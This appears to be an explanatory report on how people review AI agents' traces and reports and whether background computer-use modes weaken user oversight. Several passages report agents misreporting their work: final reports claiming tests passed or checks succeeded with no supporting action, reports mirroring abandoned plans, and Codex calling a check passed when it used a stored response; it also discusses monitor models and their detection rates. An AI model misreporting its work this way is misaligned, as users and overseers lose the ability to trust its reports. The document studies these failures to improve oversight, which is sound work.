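The user can't rely on the record alone. In studies from 2026, people who reviewed an agent's finished work accepted about a third or more of its wrong answers, however the record was laid out. Better layouts made people faster and more confident, but none clearly helped them catch more mistakes.

### What a trace contains

A trace is the stored record of an agent's steps, explanations and screenshots. Much of the research on reading traces uses Magentic-UI, an open-source research program from Microsoft, which Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, described in July 2025. For the invoice task, its trace would look roughly like this:

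| Part | Example | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Find the March invoice", "Correct the billing address", "Reply to the supplier" | The agent, with any edits the user makes before the start |
| Step descriptions | "Clicked Save on the billing page", with a reason | The agent |
| Summaries | A few lines on each finished part of the plan | The agent |
| Screenshots | The billing page with the new address in it | The software, at regular intervals |
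| Final answer | "I've updated the address and replied to the supplier" | The agent |

When the agent finishes a part of the plan, the program collapses the steps for that part under a heading, which the user can expand. The user can also ask follow-up questions, but the same agent answers them.

Only the screenshots are independent of what the agent writes, and they have gaps. When researchers prepared some of these traces for a study, they had to retake some screenshots by hand because the program had captured the page before it loaded or the agent had cited text below the part shown.

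### What the final answer leaves out

Many users will read only the agent's final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these reports with the software's log of what the agent did in 5,851 sessions with programming agents. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

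Some omission is reasonable, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. But the further agents departed from their plan, the more their reports tended to resemble it. Agents dropped an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. When they followed the plan closely, their reports matched the log better than the plan. The comparison is coarse, because it sorts everything into six broad types of action, such as reading and writing. Still, a report that resembles the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

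Some reports also described results that nothing in the log supported. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had only searched through the test files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. The 99 came from claims that simple matching couldn't settle, so the unsupported share of all claims is probably lower. An invoice agent could similarly report that it had checked the saved address when it had never reloaded the page.

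A report that leaves out a lot also doesn't indicate that something went wrong. Reports left out only slightly more (1.6 percentage points) in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Three items in the log, two in the cart

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how people read Magentic-UI's traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

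Participants were asked to run three tasks at the same time, as busy users might. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

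In the pizza task, one participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have found the mistake by checking the cart, but not by rereading the log.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two participants realized this, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

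These figures measure what the person and the agent achieved together. Without a comparison in which the agent worked alone, they can't show how many of the agent's mistakes people corrected. But some participants noticed a warning sign and didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Nine of the 12 complained that the trace was too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. Several focused on the final result and opened the details only if something in it looked odd. This saves time but is unlikely to catch a mistake that produces a plausible result.

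### Three kinds of summary

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter presentations, with the full trace still available beside them. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation design explained the answer in a short text whose underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

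Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also say they didn't have enough information, which counted as right when that was a fair conclusion.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
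| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

The Specification did best, but this is weak evidence that it was the best design. Each design had its own set of tasks, so one set may have been easier, and the difference between 9 and 15 out of 23 could be chance. People also spent longer on the Specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the Flowchart and twice for the Citation. Some found the Specification confusing because it was detached from what the agent had done, and having to look further may have helped them.

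### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Others were reassured that there was evidence, such as a screenshot for every requirement they could think of.

Checking the agent's process helped some people. One participant caught a mistake after noticing that the process had skipped one of the task's criteria. But an agent can have a good plan and still carry it out badly. It can open the right page on the right website, then read the wrong line. A summary that shows only which websites and pages the agent opened leaves out that mistake.

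In the invoice task, a summary could list only sensible steps even though the agent had taken the address from an old email signature. The drift that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured could make this worse, because an agent that departs from a good plan may still write a report that resembles the plan.

### Faster and more confident

The last of the three studies tested a full interface built around the Specification. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one it had left unknown, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. The agent ran on GPT-5, and half of its answers were wrong.

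| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two fewer right answers.

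The green ticks may have added to the misplaced confidence. The researchers placed them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. One participant complained that a tick made the system look "100% confident".

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found a similar pattern in 96 records of agents working on websites. They judged that only 25% of the steps and 42% of the pages visited were needed to check the answer. The rest were dead ends, retries and navigation. Their program, Hansel, picks out the useful pages and reopens them as live websites with the agent's searches and filters in place. An ordinary link often loses these settings, so a user who follows it may see a different list than the agent did.

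In June, 14 people used Hansel for four of eight tasks, and source links with a step-by-step log for the other four. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with Hansel and 168 without it. When the agent's answer was wrong, they still found the right one in 19 of 28 cases with Hansel and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Their confidence across all tasks averaged 6.1 out of 7 with Hansel and 4.8 without it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some people checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

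### What twelve people can and cannot show

A small study can show that a problem exists and how it arises. The pizza order is enough to show that a log can differ from the cart and that a careful person may believe the log. Interviews with a dozen people can reveal a common way of reasoning, such as trusting a process that seems sensible.

Twelve people are too few to establish how often these things happen or to rule out that an interface helps. In the last study, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with the ordinary trace. With so few cases, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the new interface raised that rate to roughly 90%. A useful improvement to 70% would probably have gone undetected, so "no meaningful gain" leaves open whether a gain exists.

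The other two results are uncertain as well. The researchers' 95% interval for the time saved includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero, and it was calculated as if several judgments by one person came from different people. Hansel's results make a real gain in speed and confidence more likely, but that study was also small.

In everyday use, people might catch fewer mistakes than the participants did. The participants knew they were looking for mistakes, and many redid the task in a browser, which they said they wouldn't bother to do for something unimportant. But everyday users might also catch more, because the participants were checking answers to unfamiliar questions. Someone who already knows their firm's new address, for example, needs much less help to spot a wrong one.

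### Failures that leave no sign

People are much better at finding a failure when something points to it. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily found the visible failures, where an automatic check failed, a comment explained the problem, and nobody could move on until the check passed. Without such a signal, they left most of the defects in place and were usually confident that the work was fine.

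The kind of check participants made mattered more than whether they checked at all. In one task, the agent's code for adding up members' charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund could, because the total should then be zero. In 23 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect, participants made only general checks, like rerunning the example.

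For the invoice task, reloading the billing page is a general check, because a wrong address would pass it too. To confirm that the address is right, the user has to compare it with a source they trust.

Feedback may help people choose better checks. After three tasks, the researchers told participants which of their solutions had been wrong. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, although they ran extra checks about as often as before. Practice could account for some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, going from 4.2 to 4.1 out of 5.

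### Software that picks out what to check

If people don't know where to look in the trace, another program might read it and show them. Sun, Yan and colleagues tested this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) with AgentMonBench, a benchmark of 300 software-engineering examples. In each example, a language model acting as a monitor has to find important choices that the user was never told about and point to the evidence.

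The benchmark has three parts of 100 examples each. In the first, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's description, and the monitor has to work out which decisions in the code the description no longer covers. In the second, they changed how five parts of each program behaved without causing any existing test to fail. The third, which is closest to reading a trace, uses real conversations between developers and agents, cut off just before the developer objected. The monitor has to name the decision that most needed confirming and cite one or two pieces of evidence from the record.

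Across eight models, the monitor cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in an average of 51% of these conversations. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of the conversations to 42% in the longest third.

Sun and colleagues also built a method that arranges the record before the monitor reads it. It groups each request with the actions that followed and the agent's response, and keeps a link to the original text. This raised the average from 51% to 56%, and the best models reached 61%. When the researchers examined the remaining failures of three models, they found that the monitor had the relevant passages every time but misidentified the decision that mattered or failed to explain it fully. People reading a trace have much the same difficulty.

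All the examples in that test contained a decision worth raising. A monitor in daily use would also read many uneventful records, so the researchers ran a second test in which half of the 100 conversations had nothing to report. These are the results with the rearranged record:

| Monitor | Flagged when the user should check | Flagged when there was nothing to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
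| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so its alerts carried little information. GLM-5.3 was more selective but missed almost half of the cases. If only one record in ten contained such a decision, about a quarter of GLM-5.3's alerts would be real:

(0.1 × 0.54) / (0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.16) ≈ 0.27

Users would probably learn to ignore such a monitor, much as they learn to approve requests without reading them.

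A monitor can still catch problems that an agent's final answer leaves out. The researchers added theirs to OpenAI's Codex and ran each of five research tasks once with it and once without. In one task, Codex had to confirm that a connection to an outside service worked. Without the monitor, it reported that the check had passed. With the monitor, it found that the check had used a stored response and no request had reached the service, so it reported the connection as unverified. In all five tasks, Codex disclosed the important problem only when the monitor was on. Five pairs of runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

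### Putting the result first

The pizza order suggests the main change to make to a trace. It should open with the state of the account after the agent has finished, read directly from the account by software. The agent's assumptions should come next, and its description of its own steps last. For the invoice task, that might look like this:

| What the record shows | Where it comes from | Mistakes it could expose |
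|---|---|---|
| The billing address before and after | The supplier's site, reloaded after saving | An unsaved form or a wrong address |
| Anything else that changed in the account | A comparison of the account's pages before and after | An overwritten warehouse address or a ticked data-sharing box |
| The reply, with its recipient and full text | The sent folder | A missing, duplicate or misdirected email |
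| "I took the new address from your email signature of June 3" | The agent, with a link to the email | An outdated source |
| Anything the agent couldn't find or didn't check | The agent and the action log | A gap that the final answer glosses over |
| The steps, folded away, with screenshots | The agent and the software | The point at which the task went wrong |

The assumptions should be prominent because an agent may settle a question in whichever way is easiest. In the tasks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used, the prices at a children's museum and an aquarium depended on whether a family lived in Washington. Magentic-UI consistently treated the family as residents for the museum, which listed all its prices on one page, and as visitors for the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box to see their price.

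Participants liked seeing the assumptions, and some found mistakes through them. But an agent can't list an assumption it doesn't recognize as one, and two participants suspected that a short list meant something was missing. A separate monitor could add to the list, though AgentMonBench suggests it would miss a lot too.

A tick in the record should mean that software has confirmed the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking every claimed result to the action that verified it and marking claims without one. For example, "Address updated" would either link to the reloaded billing page or be marked as unverified.

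Hansel's live pages would suit this kind of record, since the user could open the billing page and correct a wrong address there. However, Hansel rebuilds a page by repeating the agent's clicks. That is safe for a price filter, but on a billing form or an email the software would have to skip the clicks on "Save" and "Send".

None of these studies tested a record like this on email or account changes. They used a shopping cart, computer code and questions with a definite answer, so the design is inferred from how people missed mistakes in those tasks. The record would also come too late to stop an email, although a user who read it promptly could still correct the billing address before the next invoice went out.

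## Does hiding the agent's work weaken the user's control?

Hiding an agent's work weakens the user's control, but probably only a little, because people seldom watch closely even when they can. Removing the pause for the user's approval before a consequential action would weaken it more. The background modes released in 2026 mostly require permission to use an app, so permission to use the mail program covers both reading and sending email.

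### Four meanings of "hidden"

People call an agent's work hidden in several situations, and the user has much more control in some than in others. The table shows each situation at the moment the invoice agent saves the new address.

| Condition | In the invoice task | When the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| In view | The agent fills in the billing form on the screen in front of the user | Before the save, with quick reactions |
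| Open to inspection | The form is in a window behind the user's spreadsheet | Before the save, if the user happens to look |
| Recorded only | The agent works where nobody can look, and its software keeps screenshots | After the save |
| Unseen | The supplier's system passes the address to a delivery firm, which the agent's record doesn't cover | When a parcel goes to the wrong place |

Users may be able to open the agent's window with one click, but they need a reason to do so. They can also inspect an agent's work without seeing its screen. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a log that users can read while a coding agent works, with controls to redirect or stop the agent.

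With a recording alone, the user can no longer prevent anything and can only correct what is still correctable.

A single task can pass through all four conditions, and the user's control also depends on whether they are available to watch. Anthropic says that when Claude's Cowork runs in the cloud, it continues after the user closes the laptop, and scheduled tasks run with no device online. If the user is asleep while a task runs, a live view protects them no better than a recording would.

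### Where the 2026 products fall

The makers' documents describe the following arrangements for background work.

| Product | Visibility | What needs permission | How the user stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on an unlocked Mac (April) | Open to inspection | Each app, unless the user has chosen "Always allow" | Stop the task or take over the computer |
| Codex on a locked Mac (May) | Closest to recorded only | Locked use itself, then each app as above | Press a key or click, which relocks the Mac |
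| Claude on macOS 15 or later (September) | Open to inspection | Each app, and the full screen once per session | "At any point", according to Anthropic |
| GitHub Copilot (October) | Not specified in the announcements | Each app, unless the user always allows it | A command turns computer use off |

Codex and Claude count as open to inspection because they work in ordinary windows on the user's computer, which the user can presumably bring to the front. OpenAI advises users to cancel a task if Codex starts working in the wrong window, but users can notice this only if they are looking at the window.

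When a user sends a task from a phone to a locked Mac, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac but covers every display. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes a notice on the covered screen that Codex is using the Mac. If someone touches the keyboard or pointer, Codex relocks the Mac and can't unlock it again until the user has unlocked it by hand. Someone at the computer can therefore interrupt the agent but can't see what it is doing. The cover also protects the user's privacy by keeping passersby from reading their email.

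The record of the agent's work can also be incomplete. OpenAI warns that changes made in desktop apps may not appear in Codex's review pane until the app saves them to disk and the project tracks them. If the agent entered a new address on a supplier's website, the pane presumably wouldn't list the change, because it isn't in a project file.

Claude's background mode dates from September 2, according to Hall (2026) in *Anthropic upgrades Claude's computer use to run in the background on Mac*. Claude generally waits if the user is typing. Users can instead choose "Full control", which lets Claude take over the screen as it did before. On a help page, Anthropic tells users to monitor Claude's work, "especially early on", but the page doesn't describe a live view of the background windows.

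Claude's earlier mode for programmers was much harder to overlook. According to documentation from May, Claude hid the user's other apps while it worked but left the terminal window visible, where the user could follow the session. A notification showed the user how to stop Claude by pressing Esc, which worked from anywhere on the computer, and another appeared when Claude had finished.

GitHub (2026) announced on October 1 that Copilot could operate desktop apps on macOS and Windows, but didn't say whether it does so behind the user's windows. GitHub's *GitHub Copilot app, Universe releases* (2026), from later that month, uses the phrase "in the background", but to describe a feature that coordinates several agents on a project.

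Some desktop agents can't run in the background while the user works. As of late May, Codex took over the pointer and keyboard on Windows. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026) suggests following the task from a phone, running Codex in a virtual machine, or walking away and reviewing the findings later. A user who walks away sees as little of the work as they would if the agent ran in the background.

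None of these documents guarantees a pause before each consequential action, and OpenAI says only that Codex may ask. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds or deleting files, but warns that it may occasionally act outside those limits. Microsoft warns more directly that users shouldn't rely on its computer-use feature's requests for human input as a fail-safe, because they depend on the model's behavior and may not appear when a person would want a pause.

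Visibility and permission are separate choices. Background modes from OpenAI and Anthropic require the user's approval for each app but keep the work in the background. OpenWork's desktop agent for the Mac has a "Computer view" that shows the app window and the agent's activity, with buttons to take over or stop, but it doesn't require approval for each app or window.

### The case for working in the background

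Watching uses up the time that delegation is supposed to save. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes asking ChatGPT to create a blank magazine cover in InDesign, a layout program. The task took two and a half minutes, longer than a reasonably competent person would need, so a user who watched throughout would have done better to create the page themselves.

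Longer tasks can save the user more time. GPT-6 Astra takes 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 96 for a person. Even if the agent succeeded, a user who watched the whole run would save less than an hour. A user who did other work would save most of the 96 minutes, losing only the time needed to write the request and check the result. A user running several agents at once couldn't watch them all.

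Sharing a pointer also disrupts both the user and the agent. Bonacci (2026), in *Inside macOS window internals*, argues that many earlier desktop agents failed as products mainly because a computer has one cursor and one keyboard for one active window. If the agent brings the supplier's form to the front while the user is writing a letter, part of the letter could end up in the address field. Bonacci has an interest in the argument because he works for Cua and was introducing its background software. However, Mac users had complained for years about ordinary apps that take over keyboard input this way.

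The separation isn't complete, because the agent and the user still share files and accounts and could both edit the same draft. OpenAI recommends giving Codex a different browser if the user wants to keep browsing, which may mean signing in to the supplier's site again.

Reviewers seem to want to keep working while the agent does. Hall found computer use "a lot less helpful when it means giving over your cursor". MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* praised Codex for working in several Mac apps without bringing their windows to the front. Anthropic advertised that Claude could prepare a morning briefing while the user is on the train. This is good evidence of demand, but people can want a feature even if it makes them less safe.

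A live view of the agent's work may give users false assurance. Many people barely watch, and those who do tend to follow only what the agent is working on. A user who glances at a moving cursor and feels in control may skip a final check that would have found a mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, similarly warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. If so, hiding the work removes only a weak safeguard, and users who know they haven't watched may take the final check more seriously.

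### The case for keeping it visible

Some errors can't be undone. Once a supplier has read a mistaken reply, even a perfect record of the agent's work can only help the user see what went wrong and apologize. A user watching the window has at least a chance to stop the agent before it clicks "Send".

Background work also makes the user more dependent on the agent's report. In one of Bonacci's examples, an agent repairs a program while he keeps typing, and "I find out the fix worked because the agent tells me." Agents often claim success after failing, so the report is weak evidence that the fix worked. A user who had watched the invoice agent would know whether it reloaded the billing page.

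Background software can add its own errors. When Bonacci released Cua's driver in April, Chrome turned the driver's background right-clicks on web pages into left-clicks. An agent trying to open a menu could therefore press a button instead, in a window nobody was looking at.

The user may know relevant facts that the agent doesn't, such as that a warehouse hasn't moved or that the person who sent an invoice has since left the supplier. An agent updating the warehouse's address can ask for the new address if it's missing, but it won't ask whether the warehouse has moved if it has no reason to doubt it. A user who sees the address form open can object without waiting for a question.

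Watching the agent may also help the user answer the questions it asks. When an approval request appears, a user who has followed the task already knows which form is open, while one who has been writing a report has to work that out first and may approve the request just to get back to the report.

Agents now complete much longer tasks than they used to, which people who favor background work can cite in its support. But Zhu and Cai point out that the time a person needs for a benchmark task isn't the time an agent can safely be left unattended. Their review of research up to August 2026 finds that the evidence that agents can operate more kinds of software is better than the evidence that anyone can reliably verify or reverse what they do.

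### How much harm does watching prevent?

A simple model makes the two cases easier to compare. For a user to prevent a harmful mistake, they have to be looking, notice the mistake and stop the agent in time:

P(prevented) = P(looking) × P(noticing, if looking) × P(stopping in time, if noticed)

The figures below are invented. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful mistakes while a half-attentive user watches. The user is looking during 30 of them, notices 15 and stops seven or eight in time. If the software instead makes the agent wait for the user's answer before each of these actions, it shows the user all 100. Even if the user recognizes only 30 as mistakes, they prevent all 30.

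| Arrangement | Looking | Noticing | Stopping in time | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-attentive watching | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| The same attention divided among three agents | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Constant watching | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Enforced pause | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |

The pause does better even though the user is less likely to notice a mistake in a request than on the screen. It also does slightly better than constant watching because it gives the user time to act.

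The 30% lies between the rates measured in Yan's experiment (60%) and Anthropic's (13.6%). But late in a session, Anthropic's participants caught only about 5%, less than the half-attentive watcher's 7.5%. An agent that asks about every click could therefore lose the advantage of pausing.

The comparison also assumes that every harmful mistake passes through a pause. If only a share s of them do, the pause prevents 0.30 × s of the harm. It beats half-attentive watching when

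0.30 × s > 0.075, or s > 0.25

So the pause has to cover more than a quarter of harmful mistakes. An app-level permission may cover far fewer, because the user approves once and the agent can then save and send without asking again.

A product can offer both. Suppose the pause covers half of the harmful mistakes, and the user's chance of catching a mistake while watching doesn't affect their chance of catching it at the pause. Together, the two prevent

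0.5 × (1 − 0.925 × 0.70) + 0.5 × 0.075 ≈ 21%

Here 0.925 and 0.70 are the chances that a mistake gets past the watcher and past the pause. Hiding the work would reduce the share of mistakes caught from 21% to 15%, while removing the pause would reduce it to 7.5%. The actual loss from hiding the work could be smaller, because a user who doesn't know the right address will miss the mistake both times. It could also be larger, if watching helps people make better decisions at the pause.

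### What the pause misses

Some mistakes never involve an action that needs approval. If the invoice agent fails to send a reply, no approval request is triggered. A live view wouldn't help much, because the missing reply becomes apparent only when the agent stops, so the user has to check the sent folder.

The software can also fail to recognize an action as consequential. Chen and colleagues note that a small icon or checkbox can have disproportionate consequences, and the same is true of a form that saves automatically or a button labeled "Continue". Automatic reviewers can also miss risky actions. Since late October, Copilot users have been able to choose a mode in which, according to GitHub, a language model lets "clearly safe" commands, file access and web addresses proceed without asking. This should reduce approval fatigue, but users won't be asked about a dangerous request if the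 model misjudges it as safe.

Reading and typing can do harm too. An agent that searches for the new address might open a private message, or paste a customer's details into a website's search box. Pausing before every such step would bring back approval fatigue, so limiting which folders and sites the agent can reach would work better.

At other times the agent does pause for approval, but its request doesn't show the mistake. It may ask to save the correct address without mentioning that it has the warehouse form open, or that a data-sharing box is ticked. A person watching the agent work might have noticed either.

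Errors can also occur after approval, such as a duplicate reply or an address that the site never stored. Finding them requires checking the sent folder and the supplier's record.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can accept the three-factor model and still disagree about the numbers. Experiments could settle much of that disagreement.

| Disagreement | Experiment | Result that would favor visibility |
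|---|---|---|
| Do people look when they can? | With their consent, record when users bring the agent's window forward and what it is doing at the time | They are looking during most consequential actions |
| Does a live view add anything to a pause? | Randomly give people a view, a pause, both or neither, with the same planted mistakes | Fewer mistakes take effect with both than with the pause alone |
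| Does a live view give false assurance? | In the same groups, compare people's confidence with what they caught, and count who checks the result | People with a view are no more overconfident and check just as often |
| Does sharing a pointer cause errors? | Have people type a document while the agent works in front of them or in the background | Both arrangements produce about as many errors |
| Can users supply what they know in advance? | Give people facts the agent lacks, then have half answer questions before the start and half watch | The watchers prevent more of the resulting mistakes |

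Participants in these experiments would need their own work to do, since people who delegate a task usually have other work. The mistakes should take effect in mock accounts, so that researchers can measure the harm participants fail to prevent instead of relying on what they say they noticed.

The experiment on views and pauses would need roughly 640 planted mistakes in each of the two groups it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 21%. It would need more if each person faced several mistakes, because the same person's results tend to be similar.

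Even with good numbers, people could disagree about whether watching is worth the time. Suppose the agent makes a harmful mistake in one task out of ten, and the user watches the screen for 12 minutes of each 40-minute task. If the live view prevents an extra 6.4% of harmful mistakes, as in the example above, the user would watch for about 31 hours per mistake prevented. Few people would spend that long to avoid correcting a billing address, but a company might if the mistake could expose its employees' records.
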